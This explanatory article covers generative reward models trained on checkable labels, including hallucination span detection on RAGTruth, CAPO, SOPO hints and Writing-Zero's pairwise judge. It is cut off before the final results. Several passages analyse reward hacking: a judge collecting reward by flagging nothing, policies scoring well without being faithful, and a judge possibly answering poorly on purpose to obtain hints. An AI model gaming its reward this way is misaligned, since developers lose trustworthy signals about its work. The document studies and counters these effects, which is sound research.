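# Generative reward models for faithfulness and writing quality, trained on checkable labels

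## What is a generative reward model, and what makes its feedback verifiable?

A generative reward model is a language model that writes an assessment of a text and ends with a verdict or a score, which can serve as the reward for training another language model. Developers use these reward models for qualities that no simple program can measure, such as whether a summary is faithful to its source or whether a story reads well. Feedback is verifiable when it comes from a program that compares an output with a stored label or a fixed rule, such as by checking the final number in a solved equation. A generative reward model can get this kind of feedback during its own training, when a program checks its verdicts against labels, such as human readers' marks on unsupported passages. Developers then use its verdicts to train other models, whose outputs nobody has labeled.

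In reinforcement learning, the model being trained, called the policy, produces a text, receives a numerical reward for it, and shifts towards the kind of text that scored higher. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, sets out the usual recipe: train a model to follow instructions, collect human preferences and fit a reward model to them, then optimise the language model against the reward model's ratings. He describes the resulting signal as "at best a proxy objective", since the reward model only approximates what people want. He treats reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards as a newer, separate kind of training for domains where answers can be checked.

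### Scalar and generative judges

A scalar reward model reads a text and returns one number, with no words to accompany it. Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues (2024), in *Generative Verifiers*, describe the common version for mathematics: developers fine-tune a language model as a classifier, and its output, between 0 and 1, estimates the probability that a solution is correct. Their own alternative keeps the model's ability to write. They put the question "Is the answer correct (Yes/No)?" to the model and take the probability of the word "Yes" as the score. In the stronger variant the model first writes out a step-by-step check $v$ of solution $y$ to problem $x$, so that the score becomes

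$$r(x,y) = p_\theta(\text{Yes} \mid x, y, v).$$

Because each check can go wrong in its own way, Zhang and colleagues sample 32 of them and average the scores.

In one of their examples, a man replaces a $60 cable package with streaming. Netflix costs $10, and Hulu and Disney Plus cost $10 each, less 20% for taking both. The proposed solution treats $10 as the price of the pair, so it charges $8 for the two instead of $16. A scalar model gave this wrong solution a score of 0.999. The generative verifier recomputed the price of the bundle, found the mismatch, and gave it 0.0015. This example is hand-picked, but the aggregate results also favor the verifier. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, using it to pick the best of several candidate solutions raised the share of problems solved from 73% to 93.4%. In these experiments, the verifier only chose among finished solutions and was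 not used to train the model that wrote them.

*Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling* (2025) lists an intermediate, semi-scalar type, which produces both a written comment and a separate number. It treats the form of the reward as independent of the choice between pointwise and pairwise judging. A pointwise judge scores one text by itself, while a pairwise judge reads two texts written for the same prompt and names the better one, so it cannot judge a single text. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025), a survey, recommends pointwise models where each candidate needs its own score and pairwise models where relative quality matters more. *RewardAnything* (2025) points out that the work of pointwise scoring grows with the number of texts $n$, while that of comparing all pairs grows with $n^2$. Sixteen texts need 16 separate scores but 120 comparisons.

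### Faithful, correct and well written

The kind of judging that suits a task depends on the quality being judged. For example, a source might read, "The Eiffel Tower opened in 1889 as the entrance to a world's fair in Paris. The plan was to take it down after twenty years." Here are three possible summaries.

| Summary | Faithful to the source | Correct | Well written |
|---|---|---|---|
| A. "The Eiffel Tower opened in 1889. It was an entrance. The entrance was for a fair in Paris. The plan was to take it down after twenty years." | Yes | Yes | No |
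| B. "Gustave Eiffel's firm built the tower as the gateway to the Paris world's fair of 1889, and it was due to come down after twenty years." | No: the source does not name the builder | Yes | Yes |
| C. "The Eiffel Tower opened in 1889 as the gateway to a Paris world's fair, and it was due to come down after only ten years." | No: the source gives twenty years | No | Yes |

Faithfulness depends only on whether the supplied source supports the text, while correctness depends on whether the text is true. The extra detail in Summary B is correct but not faithful. If the source had misprinted the year as 1899, a summary that repeated 1899 would be faithful but incorrect.

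Pointwise judging suits faithfulness because a judge can read the source and summary B, without seeing another summary, and point to the words about Eiffel's firm. Writing quality has no agreed scale. Few readers could say whether B deserves a 7 or an 8, but most would prefer it to A, and a program can check a pairwise judge against a record of such preferences. The two judgements can conflict in training, since B wins the comparison with A but fails the check against the source.

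### Training the judge on stored labels

Work of this kind has two stages, judge training and policy training, and *HARPO* (Yu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), a study from Huawei, includes both. In judge training, the judge itself is trained by reinforcement learning. It receives a source and a response, writes an assessment, and lists the passages it considers unsupported. A program compares this list with the passages human annotators have already marked and gives a higher reward the closer the match, measured by span-F1, which counts overlap in characters. For writing, the program checks whether the judge picked the text labelled as better in a stored preference. The labels depend on human judgement, but the comparison is mechanical, so anyone who has the labels can repeat it.

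The labels for faithfulness come mostly from *RAGTruth* (Niu, Wu and colleagues, 2024), a corpus of responses to prompts that include source material, a set-up known as retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). The corpus covers three tasks: answering everyday questions from three retrieved passages, describing a restaurant or bar from structured data and customer reviews, and summarising news articles. Six models, including GPT-4, Mistral-7B and three sizes of Llama 2, each wrote one response to every input.

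| Task | Inputs | Responses | Responses with a hallucinated span | Marked spans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question answering | 989 | 5,934 | 29.1% | 2,927 |
| Data-to-text writing | 1,033 | 6,198 | 68.6% | 9,290 |
| News summarisation | 943 | 5,658 | 29.8% | 2,072 |
| All | 2,965 | 17,790 | 43.1% | 14,289 |

Annotators marked the exact span of text that the source did not support and labeled it as either a conflict with the source or baseless information, and as either evident or subtle. In one response, for instance, they marked the claim that the best 3D ultrasound pictures come between 20 and 32 weeks of pregnancy, because the source passage gives 24 to 30 weeks. They also marked, with an extra tag, statements that may well be true but do not appear in the source, such as a statement that a restaurant accepts credit cards. The words about Eiffel's firm in summary B count as a hallucinated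 span by that rule. A judge trained on RAGTruth therefore learns to assess faithfulness to the source, and will flag some true statements by design.

Two people labelled each response independently. They agreed 91.8% of the time on whether a response contained a hallucination and 78.8% of the time on the spans, so the labels are more reliable on whether a hallucination is present than on exactly where it begins and ends. Responses on which they differed considerably received a third review. Niu and colleagues set aside 450 inputs for testing, 150 from each task, which gives 2,700 test responses and leaves 15,090 for training. *LUMINA* (2025) reports the same split.

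Relying on one corpus is risky. *CORTEX* (2026) identifies RAGTruth as the only public RAG benchmark, to its authors' knowledge, with human-marked spans fine enough for testing on single tokens, the word fragments that models process. *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution* (2025) warns that surface features of the data may correlate with the label, partly because hallucination is much more common in the data-to-text task. A detector that merely recognised business descriptions and flagged them all would be right more than two times in three. RAGTruth's responses also come from 2023 models, whose errors may differ from those of newer models.

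### Using the judge on texts without labels

For policy training, Yu and colleagues used 2,217 summarisation prompts from RAGTruth, 1,452 question-answering prompts from HaluEval (another hallucination dataset), and 3,000 creative-writing prompts. The policy sampled several outputs, or rollouts, for each prompt, and the finished judge scored them. These outputs have no stored labels, even when the prompt comes from RAGTruth, because its annotators labelled only the outputs of six older models. The reward is therefore the judge's prediction of what an annotator would say.

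Only judge training is verifiable in the strict sense. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that a clean verdict does not guarantee a clean response. In their own test on RAGTruth's summaries, the judge caught 60.78% of the responses that annotators had marked as hallucinated and passed the rest as faithful. It may catch a smaller share during policy training. Pan, Liang and Lin (2026), in *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning*, note that a policy's outputs drift further from the reward model's training data as the policy trains, so the reward model has to extrapolate. A policy may also find outputs that score well without being any more faithful, which is reward hacking.

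How a verdict changes the policy depends on the training algorithm. Yu and colleagues use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) in both stages, a method that *Part I* (2025), a study of reinforcement-learning techniques, traces to the mathematics model DeepSeekMath. GRPO needs no separate network to estimate how much reward to expect. It samples a group of $K$ rollouts for one prompt and grades each on the curve:

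$$\hat{A}_k = \frac{R_k - \operatorname{mean}(R_1,\dots,R_K)}{\operatorname{std}(R_1,\dots,R_K)}$$

Here $R_k$ is the reward of rollout $k$, and $\hat{A}_k$ is its advantage, or its weight in the update. Suppose a judge gives 1 to a summary it labels faithful and 0 to any other, and four rollouts receive 1, 1, 0 and 0. The mean is 0.5. Each reward is 0.5 from the mean, so the standard deviation is also 0.5 if one divides by the group size, as *Klear-Reasoner* (2025) does. The advantages are +1, +1, −1 and −1. The update makes every token of the first two summaries more probable and every token of the last two less probable. The size of each step is limited, and a penalty discourages the model from moving away from a reference model.

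If the judge overlooks the unsupported claim in the third summary, the rewards become 1, 1, 1 and 0, the mean rises to 0.75, and the standard deviation falls to about 0.43. The third summary's advantage rises from −1 to about +0.58, so the policy learns to write more like it. If all four rollouts earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from that prompt. The formula also gives rewards of 1, 1, 0.9 and 0.9 the same advantages as 1, 1, 0 and 0, so a judge's slight preference can affect the policy as much as a clear one.

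### From mathematics to free text

Zhang and colleagues worked on problems with known answers. Su, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Crossing the Reward Bridge*, extended such judges to subjects where answers exist but are hard to check with simple rules. They collected exam questions with reference answers, many written by experts, in mathematics and dozens of other subjects, including medicine, law and economics. They found that rules could check only 60.3% of the mathematics problems (those with a single numerical answer) and 45.4% of the wider set. Their judge reads the question, the last step of the response and the reference answer, then outputs 1 for a match or 0 otherwise. The reward is either that digit or a value between 0 and 1 based on the digit's probability.

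The 7-billion-parameter judge learned from 160,000 verdicts by Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, a model ten times its size. As the policy's training set grew from 20,000 to 100,000 examples, its accuracy on the multi-subject questions fell from 26.2% to 16.9% with a rule-based reward but rose from 30.8% to 35.0% with the judge. However, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct also graded the final answers. Its grades agreed closely with those of GPT-4o (a Cohen's kappa above 0.86, where 1 is perfect agreement), which makes the result more credible but not independent. In the conference version of the paper, Su, Yu and colleagues (2026) add that strong language models also agree well with human evaluators when they have a reference answer, and report gains on seven benchmarks outside the training data.

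With a reference answer, the judge only has to decide whether two answers match. Summaries and stories have no single right answer, and much of the later work tries other labels or other ways of using them. *IRPM* (2026) trains a pointwise judge on pairwise preferences. The judge samples several scores for the preferred text and several for the rejected one, and the reward for each score depends on how it compares with the other text's scores. *RRC* (2026) reports that pointwise generative judges tend to give almost the same score to texts of similar quality, which leaves little to learn from under GRPO, so it builds its rewards from rankings instead. *SOPO* (2026) trains a 4-billion-parameter detector with a span-F1 reward and tests it on RAGTruth. Yu and colleagues trained one judge of the same size on both span labels and writing preferences, then used its verdicts to train policies of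 1.7 to 8 billion parameters.

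## How is a judge trained to find statements the source does not support?

In *Learning to Reason for Hallucination Span Detection*, Su, Hu and colleagues (2026) used the same kind of span-F1 reward as Yu and colleagues to train a judge to find unsupported passages. The researchers, from Apple and National Taiwan University, believe their method, RL4HS, was the first to use reinforcement learning to train a span detector that reasons in writing. Most earlier work addressed only whether a response contained a hallucination, not where.

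### From a quotation to character positions

In RL4HS, the judge reads a source and a response. It is prompted to reason in numbered steps and then list the unsupported passages in JSON, a text format that programs can read. If it finds none, it returns an empty list.

For example, the source data for Benchmark Eatery, a restaurant in Santa Barbara, mention outdoor seating, free Wi-Fi and takeout, but not catering. A machine-written article claimed the restaurant offered all four. Before training, the judge (Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a general-purpose model) included catering among the restaurant's services as if it were in the data, and returned an empty list of unsupported statements. After training, it returned a list with one entry, "catering services".

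A program then searches the response for the quoted words and records where they start and end, so the judge doesn't have to count characters. The judge must quote accurately, because the search would not find a loose paraphrase.

Other detectors classify each token as supported or unsupported, which directly shows where the unsupported text is. Su and colleagues preferred a written list because a model can reason before writing one, and they saw no clear way to add reasoning to a token classifier.

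On RAGTruth, reasoning made almost no difference to the untrained 7B model, which averaged a span-F1 of 16.0 out of 100 when it answered directly and 16.2 when it reasoned first. Su and colleagues then sampled up to 100 answers for each response and used the labels to pick the best one. The advantage of reasoning grew as they sampled more answers. A judge in use has no labels to pick with, so it could not achieve these scores. But the scores showed that the model could sometimes reason its way to a good answer, which reinforcement learning could then reward.

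### Scoring the overlap

Let $G$ be the set of character positions that the annotators marked and $P$ the set that the judge's quotations cover. Then

$$\text{precision} = \frac{|P \cap G|}{|P|}, \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{|P \cap G|}{|G|}, \qquad \text{span-F1} = \frac{2 \cdot \text{precision} \cdot \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}.$$

Suppose the annotators marked characters 101 to 140 of a response, and the judge's quotation covers characters 111 to 160. The true span has 40 characters, the predicted span has 50, and they share 30. Precision is 30/50 = 0.60, recall is 30/40 = 0.75, and span-F1 is 0.90/1.35, or about 0.67. If the judge instead quoted an entire 800-character response, recall would be 1.00, but precision would be 0.05 and span-F1 about 0.10.

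The reward for each answer is its span-F1. When the annotators marked nothing and the judge returns an empty list, the denominator of span-F1 is zero, so Su and colleagues set the reward to 1. The reward is 0 if the judge lists spans when the annotators marked none, or returns an empty list when they marked some.

When the marked span is short, a judge can find the error and still receive a low reward. Summary C of the Eiffel Tower had the tower due to come down after "ten years", where the source gave twenty. If the annotators marked only those two words (nine characters) and the judge quoted "it was due to come down after only ten years" (44 characters), the judge would receive about 0.34. *SOPO* gives this as a reason for unstable training, since a difference of one token can cut the reward from 1.0 to 0.2 when the marked span is a few words long.

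For testing, Su and colleagues instead pool the characters from all the responses in a task and calculate one span-F1. A correct empty list earns full reward in training, but it doesn't raise the test score because it adds no characters to the pool.

### Why training favours an empty list

The judge can get the full reward on a clean response by returning an empty list, but on a flawed one it has to find the right passage and quote about the right amount of it, and small errors greatly reduce the reward. Su and colleagues found that this difference biases training toward reporting nothing. When they calculated advantages for the untrained model's answers, those that reported nothing consistently received higher values than those that reported something.

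In an invented case of this, a judge samples four answers for a clean response and four for a flawed one. For the clean response, two answers are empty and two raise a false alarm. For the flawed response, two are empty, one quotes the wrong passage, and one overlaps the marked span as in the worked example and receives a reward of 0.67.

| Response | Judge's answer | Reward | Advantage under GRPO | Advantage if a correct empty list earns 0.5 | Advantage if clean responses count half |
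|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | Empty list (two answers) | 1 | +1.00 | +1.00 | +0.50 |
| Clean | False alarm (two answers) | 0 | −1.00 | −1.00 | −0.50 |
| Flawed | Empty list (two answers) | 0 | −0.58 | −0.58 | −0.58 |
| Flawed | Wrong passage (one answer) | 0 | −0.58 | −0.58 | −0.58 |
| Flawed | Partial overlap (one answer) | 0.67 | +1.73 | +1.73 | +1.73 |
| Both | Average for the four empty lists | | +0.21 | +0.21 | −0.04 |
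| Both | Average for the four lists with an entry | | −0.21 | −0.21 | +0.04 |

Half of the empty lists were wrong, but their average advantage under GRPO is still positive. This trains the judge to return empty lists more often, including for some flawed responses.

Lowering the reward for a correct empty list does not help, because the clean group's advantages stay the same. Halving it changes the group's rewards from 1, 1, 0 and 0 to 0.5, 0.5, 0 and 0. The mean falls from 0.5 to 0.25, but the standard deviation also falls from 0.5 to 0.25. The advantages are (0.5 − 0.25)/0.25 = +1 and (0 − 0.25)/0.25 = −1, as before. Any other positive factor cancels out in the same way.

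Su and colleagues' correction, Class-Aware Policy Optimization (CAPO), applies the factor after the division. It multiplies every advantage from a clean response by 0.5, a value they chose on validation data, and leaves advantages from flawed responses unchanged. This removes the preference for empty lists in the invented case, but in real training the balance depends on how often the judge makes each kind of mistake.

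Under plain GRPO, precision stayed fairly high while recall gradually fell. A surplus of clean examples does not explain the drop, because Su and colleagues had already weighted the 5,534 flawed responses in the training split to count as much as the 6,725 clean ones. They describe the drop as reward hacking, because the judge was collecting reward by flagging nothing. With CAPO, recall held steady.

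They also tried Dr. GRPO, a variant that does not divide by the standard deviation, so smaller rewards produce smaller advantages. Rewards of 0.5, 0.5, 0 and 0 give advantages of +0.25 and −0.25, where full rewards would give +0.5 and −0.5. As they cut the reward for a correct empty list from 1 to 0.5 and then to 0.1, recall rose from 45.8 to 49.4 and 52.3, while precision fell from 64.1 to 62.2 and 53.6. (These figures come from their results table, but their discussion describes the opposite effect.) The best of the three settings averaged 54.7, slightly above plain GRPO at 54.2 and below CAPO at 55.9. They conclude that rescaling the reward cannot solve the problem, but the 1.2-point gap between this setting and CAPO is weak evidence for that, given how much some of the scores varied.

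### Results on RAGTruth

Su and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 models with 7 and 14 billion parameters, sampling 16 answers for each response. They compared these models with models of the same sizes trained by supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on the marked spans, and with larger models not trained on the task. The precision and recall below are averages over the three tasks.

| Judge | Summaries | Question answering | Data-to-text | Average span-F1 | Precision | Recall |
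|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3, prompted | 48.5 | 49.9 | 55.2 | 51.2 | 43.2 | 63.0 |
| 7B, SFT | 44.1 | 51.3 | 54.8 | 50.1 | 54.1 | 47.0 |
| 7B, GRPO | 51.2 | 55.0 | 56.3 | 54.2 | 64.9 | 47.3 |
| 7B, CAPO | 50.9 | 56.4 | 60.4 | 55.9 | 62.9 | 51.2 |
| 14B, SFT | 52.7 | 53.9 | 59.6 | 55.4 | 57.4 | 53.8 |
| 14B, CAPO | 57.6 | 54.8 | 62.6 | 58.3 | 61.3 | 56.1 |

At 7B, GRPO beat SFT by 4.1 points, and CAPO added 1.7 more. Most of CAPO's gain came from data-to-text writing, where span-F1 rose by 4.1 points and the standard deviations were 0.5 or less. Span-F1 fell by 0.3 on summaries and rose by 1.4 on question answering, but the question-answering gain could easily be noise because the standard deviations there were 2.4 for GRPO and 4.4 for CAPO. Data-to-text is also the only task where most responses contain a hallucination, so a habit of reporting nothing would do the most damage there.

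The SFT models learned to list spans without reasoning, while the others reasoned first and were trained with reinforcement learning. Su and colleagues had no examples of good reasoning to fine-tune on, so the 4.1-point difference does not separate the benefit of reasoning from that of reinforcement learning.

o3, an OpenAI reasoning model from 2025, had higher recall than any of the trained judges in the table but much lower precision. GPT-5 went further in the same direction, with recall of 71.2 and precision of 30.0. The trained judges had seen thousands of examples of what RAGTruth's annotators mark and where they stop. Part of their lead may come from learning those conventions, and it need not mean that they notice more errors.

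To test whether the skill carries over, Su and colleagues trained a 7B judge on two of the three tasks and tested it on the third, repeating this for each task. It beat GPT-4o-mini and the open reasoning models they tested, which often scored below 40. They describe it as competitive with GPT-5-mini and GPT-5, and as approaching the judge trained on all three tasks. Those descriptions are hard to reconcile, since GPT-5-mini averaged 44.5 and the judge trained on all three tasks averaged 55.9. The test is also fairly easy because the same six models wrote the responses for all three tasks and the labels follow the same annotation scheme.

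Some errors remained after training. Su and colleagues report that converting opening hours between the 24-hour and 12-hour clocks commonly caused confusion.

### Giving the judge hints during training

*SOPO*, from researchers at Patsnap, identifies two problems besides span-F1's harshness on short spans. First, every answer in the group may earn 0 on a hard example, which leaves the judge nothing to learn from. Sampling more answers helps with hard examples but is wasted on easy ones, where every answer is already right. Second, the judge's reasoning tends to grow longer during training without becoming more accurate.

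Its remedy is to let the judge try again. When an answer scores below 0.6, a larger teacher model steps in with a probability of 0.6. The teacher sees the correct spans but has instructions not to reveal them. It points to the first faulty step in the judge's reasoning, briefly explains the error, and asks a leading question. For the restaurant article, it might point to the step that lists the services and ask which of them appear in the data. The judge then answers again, with at most six attempts in total. At test time, it gets one attempt and no hints.

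A judge could exploit this arrangement by giving a poor first answer to get a hint. To discourage that, the reward is the average over all attempts, and each extra attempt takes another 20% off that average. Two attempts that earn 0.6 and 0.7 average 0.65, which the penalty reduces to 0.52, while a single attempt that earns 0.65 is not reduced. The penalty is applied before GRPO normalises the rewards in each group. Normalisation would cancel a change that halved every reward in a group, but it does not cancel this penalty, which lowers only some of them.

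*SOPO* calls CAPO's scaling after normalisation mathematically unsound, arguing that the advantages in a group should add up to zero. The objection holds when answers in the same group get different factors, and the researchers saw training become unstable when they applied their own penalty for extra attempts after normalisation. But CAPO, as Su and colleagues describe it, gives every answer to a clean response the same factor. In the invented case, the scaled advantages are +0.5, +0.5, −0.5 and −0.5, which still add up to zero.

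The *SOPO* experiments started from a newer 4B reasoning model, Qwen3-4B-2507, which scored 43.6 before training. Gemini-2.5-Flash generated several reasoned answers for each of 5,090 training examples, and the researchers fine-tuned the model on the answers with the highest span-F1. They then used the other 10,000 examples for reinforcement learning, with GRPO, CAPO or hints. The next table gives span scores pooled across all tasks, and scores for the simpler question of whether a response contains any hallucination.

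| 4B judge | Span-F1 | Span precision | Span recall | Yes-or-no F1 | Yes-or-no precision | Yes-or-no recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 58.7 | 57.5 | 59.9 | 84.7 | 83.4 | 86.0 |
| Then GRPO | 60.2 | 66.4 | 55.1 | 84.0 | 87.9 | 80.5 |
| Then CAPO | 60.4 | 62.2 | 58.7 | 83.9 | 83.0 | 84.8 |
| Then GRPO with hints | 63.3 | 67.3 | 59.8 | 84.8 | 88.0 | 81.9 |

Averaged over ten test runs, hints raised span-F1 by 3.85 points over GRPO (95% interval 1.33 to 6.57) and 3.59 points over CAPO (1.52 to 5.75). These intervals cover variation in the test answers but not in training, because the researchers did not repeat the training with different random seeds. They also selected the test runs by span-F1. Training with hints took 18.9% more computation, but a checkpoint trained with about as much computation as GRPO still led it by 3.47 points. The judge trained with hints also gave shorter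 answers, averaging 751 tokens against 1,250 for GRPO.

Hints added 1.9 points for a 1.7B judge, 3.1 for the 4B judge and only 0.4 for an older 8B judge. The 4B judge's score also depended on what the hints contained. It scored 59.5 with the explanation alone, which is below plain GRPO, and 62.3 with the question alone. When the teacher could reveal facts from the answer, the judge scored 61.7, although the rewards at the end of training were almost as high as with the original hints. *SOPO* attributes the lower score to overfitting.

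There is less evidence on the hardest examples. *SOPO* reports that hints raised the mean span-F1 from 0.309 to 0.557 for one group with very short spans, but that group is half a percent of the examples, which would be at most 14 of the 2,700 test responses.

These scores are not directly comparable with those in RL4HS, which averages the three tasks' scores and uses 875 of the 900 question-answering test responses. *SOPO* recalculates the RL4HS results with all characters pooled, which gives 56.9 for the 7B judge and 58.3 for the 14B judge. By the same calculation, an earlier detector, LettuceDetect-Large, scores slightly higher than both, at 58.9.

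The *SOPO* baselines also provide a separate test of Su and colleagues' findings. Plain GRPO again made the judge less likely to report anything, and span recall fell from 59.9 to 55.1. CAPO recovered most of the lost recall but lowered precision, so span-F1 barely changed. Reinforcement learning also contributed less than it did in RL4HS. Fine-tuning on good reasoning had already raised the model's score from 43.6 to 58.7, and GRPO added only 1.5 points. But the score fell to 50.1 when the researchers trained the same fine-tuned model further on reasoning that the 80B teacher had written with the correct spans in view.

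CAPO had only a small effect on span-F1 on RAGTruth, but it did better on LLM-AggreFact, a collection of datasets for checking claims against sources. There it reached a balanced accuracy of 75.3%, compared with 72.6% for GRPO. The judge trained with hints reached 75.9%, but its checkpoint trained with roughly as much compute as GRPO scored 75.2%, no better than CAPO.

For a judge whose verdict will serve as a reward, the yes-or-no scores may matter more than the span scores. None of the three forms of reinforcement learning improved the yes-or-no F1 by more than 0.1 points over SFT, and all three lowered recall. The SFT judge caught 71.1% of the hallucinated summaries, compared with 59.8% for the GRPO judge, 65.7% for the CAPO judge and 64.7% for the judge trained with hints. The judge with the best span-F1 would therefore give full reward to more unfaithful summaries than the SFT model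 it started from.

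## How can a judgement of writing quality be trained against a checkable label?

A program that checks a writing judge's verdict against a reader's stored preference tests only whether the two match. If the reader chose the worse text, the judge is rewarded for choosing it too. The program also doesn't check the judge's written assessment, so a matching verdict gets full reward even when the reasons given for it are poor.

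In *Writing-Zero*, Jia, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained a judge this way at Alibaba, then used its verdicts to train a model to write, mainly in Chinese. Both models started from Qwen3-32B-Base, a 32-billion-parameter model that had only been pretrained.

### From 30,000 preferences to 1,000 examples

Alibaba had about 200,000 recorded preferences, and 30,000 of them concerned writing. Jia and colleagues trained a scalar reward model on the full set and used it to score both texts in every writing pair. They kept about 10,000 pairs in which the preferred text scored high and well above the other. This filter probably removed many careless labels, but also many pairs in which the two texts were close in quality. It also left the generative judge with few examples of the cases a scalar model gets wrong.

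The judge reads a request, two responses and some general principles of good writing. It then writes its own principles for that request. For a wedding toast, one principle might be that the jokes should not embarrass the couple. The judge assesses both responses against these principles and gives each a score between 0 and 10, which can include decimals. Jia and colleagues adapted this format from *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling*.

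The base model first needed examples of such assessments. Jia and colleagues took 1,000 pairs, put each in both orders, and had Claude 3.5 Sonnet assess all 2,000 versions. Claude gave the higher score to whichever text came first about 60% of the time, so they kept a pair only if its verdict matched the record in both orders. Always choosing the first text would fail this test on every pair, and choosing at random would pass it a quarter of the time. 500 pairs passed, which gave 1,000 examples for fine-tuning.

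### Scoring a verdict

Jia and colleagues then trained the judge with GRPO on two rewards. The format reward is 1 if both scores lie between 0 and 10, and −1 otherwise. The accuracy reward depends on $S_c$, the score of the preferred text, and $S_r$, the score of the rejected one:

$$R_{\text{acc}} = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } S_c - S_r \ge 2 \\ (S_c - S_r)/2 & \text{if } 0 < S_c - S_r < 2 \\ 0 & \text{if } S_c = S_r \\ -1 & \text{if } S_c < S_r \end{cases}$$

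If the judge gives the preferred text 7.5 and the other 7.0, the reward is 0.5/2 = 0.25. If it reverses the scores, the reward is −1. This margin rule is meant to make the judge more sensitive to small differences between texts.

The rule also encourages wide gaps when the judge is unsure. Suppose the judge picks the preferred text 60% of the time on a certain kind of pair. With a gap of half a point, its average reward is 0.6 × 0.25 − 0.4 × 1 = −0.25. With a gap of two points, it is 0.6 − 0.4 = +0.20. The judge maximises its average reward by separating the scores by at least two points whichever text it favours, so the size of the gap is a poor guide to its confidence. Under GRPO, a correct verdict with a narrow gap can even get a slightly negative advantage. For example, if four verdicts earn rewards of 1, 1, 0.25 and −1, the average is 0.31, and the third verdict falls below it.

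Jia and colleagues stopped training early because filling each batch had become too slow. They discarded any pair on which the judge's sampled verdicts were all correct or all wrong, because such a pair offers little to learn from, and late in training this removed more than 95% of the pairs. The judge's accuracy on test pairs had not clearly levelled off when they stopped.

### Correcting for position bias

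A judge has position bias if the order of the two texts affects its verdict. After fine-tuning, the Alibaba judge tended to favour the second text, although Claude had favoured the first and the fine-tuning examples contained both orders equally often. The pairs for reinforcement learning were also balanced, so an unbiased judge would choose the first text half the time. Reinforcement learning brought the average share of verdicts for the first text close to half without any other correction, because favouring either position lowers accuracy. But the share still varied a lot between batches.

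To reduce this variation, Jia and colleagues rescaled the advantages of correct verdicts. If 60 of 100 verdicts in a batch favour the first text and 40 favour the second, the advantage of a correct verdict is multiplied by 40/50 = 0.8 when it favours the first text and by 60/50 = 1.2 when it favours the second. Because wrong verdicts keep their original advantages, the advantages in a group of answers to the same prompt no longer add up to zero. *SOPO*'s objection to scaling after normalisation therefore applies here, though it did not apply to CAPO. Jia and colleagues report that the share varied less between batches with the correction, but they do not compare the judge's accuracy with and without it.

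Position bias can also distort a test. *EnGRICH* (2026), a paper on judges trained with human critiques, presents every test pair in both orders and averages the two accuracies, so a judge that always chose the first text would score 50%. Averaging makes the test fair, but it does not remove the bias from a single verdict used as a reward.

### How often the judge matches the record

Jia and colleagues tested the judge on 1,036 pairs of creative, cultural and workplace writing and 831 pairs of everyday writing, such as text messages and social media posts. They also tested it on RewardBench, a general English benchmark of chat, reasoning and safety. The figures are percentages of pairs on which each model agreed with the label. Guessing would give about 50%.

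| Model | Creative and cultural | Everyday | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba's scalar reward model | 64.7 | 62.8 | 92.9 |
| Alibaba's generative judge | 57.5 | 54.8 | 87.4 |
| The same judge, majority of eight votes | 59.2 | 57.6 | not reported |
| Skywork-Reward 27B, a public scalar model | 56.4 | 56.3 | 94.3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, prompted | 53.0 | 46.8 | 84.2 |

The generative judge beat Claude on every test but trailed the in-house scalar model by 7 to 8 points on writing. Jia and colleagues attribute the gap to training data, since the scalar model was trained on 200,000 pairs and the judge on about 10,000. The judge led Skywork-Reward by 1.1 points on creative writing, which is less than the sampling error for a test of that size, and trailed it on everyday writing.

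### Turning comparisons into rewards

GRPO needs a reward for each rollout, which a pairwise judge cannot give directly. Bootstrapped Relative Policy Optimization (BRPO), Jia and colleagues' algorithm for training the writer, picks one rollout at random as a reference and compares the others with it. For a group of 16, this takes 15 comparisons instead of 120. The advantage of rollout $i$ is

$$\hat{A}_i = \begin{cases} +1 & \text{if } S_i > S_{\text{ref}} \text{ in every vote} \\ -1 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

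Only the order of the two scores matters, so the judge's exaggerated gaps have no effect here. The reference comes from the current group, so it improves as the policy does. Jia and colleagues had considered using the best rollout from an earlier round instead, but the policy would soon surpass it.

If a randomly chosen reference is unusually good or bad, almost every other rollout gets the same advantage. BRPO discards a prompt if the absolute value of the sum of its rewards exceeds 60% of the group size. With 16 rewards, it keeps a prompt if they split 12 to 4 and discards it if they split 13 to 3.

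### Whether the advantages average zero

Jia and colleagues state that the advantages have an expected value of zero and so need no normalisation. Whether that is true depends on the judge. Suppose the judge ranks A above B, B above C, and C above D in a group of four rollouts, each equally likely to be the reference.

| Reference | Rewards with a clear ranking | Sum | Rewards if B and C tie | Sum |
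|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | B −1, C −1, D −1 | −3 | B −1, C −1, D −1 | −3 |
| B | A +1, C −1, D −1 | −1 | A +1, C −1, D −1 | −1 |
| C | A +1, B +1, D −1 | +1 | A +1, B −1, D −1 | −1 |
| D | A +1, B +1, C +1 | +3 | A +1, B +1, C +1 | +3 |
| Average per reward | | 0 | | −0.17 |

With a clear ranking, the claim holds as an average over the choice of reference, although the rewards in any one group can be far from balanced. With a tie, it fails. B loses when C is the reference, and C loses when B is. In general, if a share $t$ of comparisons end in a tie or a split vote, a rollout wins $(1-t)/2$ of the time and loses the rest, so the average advantage is

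$$\frac{1-t}{2} - \frac{1+t}{2} = -t.$$

Decimal scores should keep exact ties rare, but split votes may be common. In one run, Jia and colleagues took two votes on each comparison. If two texts are evenly matched and each vote is a coin toss, the votes split half the time and the average advantage is −0.5. They leave open whether a split vote should earn 0 instead, which would return the average to zero.

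Position bias can shift the average too. If the judge always read the reference second and favoured the first text in 55% of evenly matched pairs, the average advantage would be +0.10.

In theory, an equal shift for every rollout cancels out over many samples and only makes the updates noisier. The treatment of ties does more direct harm, because the update equally discourages a text that ties with the reference and one that is much worse.

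### Results for the trained writers

Jia and colleagues trained two writing models with the judge and BRPO. Writing-Zero started from the base model, and Writing-R1 started from an in-house model that had already had supervised fine-tuning. For comparison, they also trained both starting models with the scalar reward model and GRPO.

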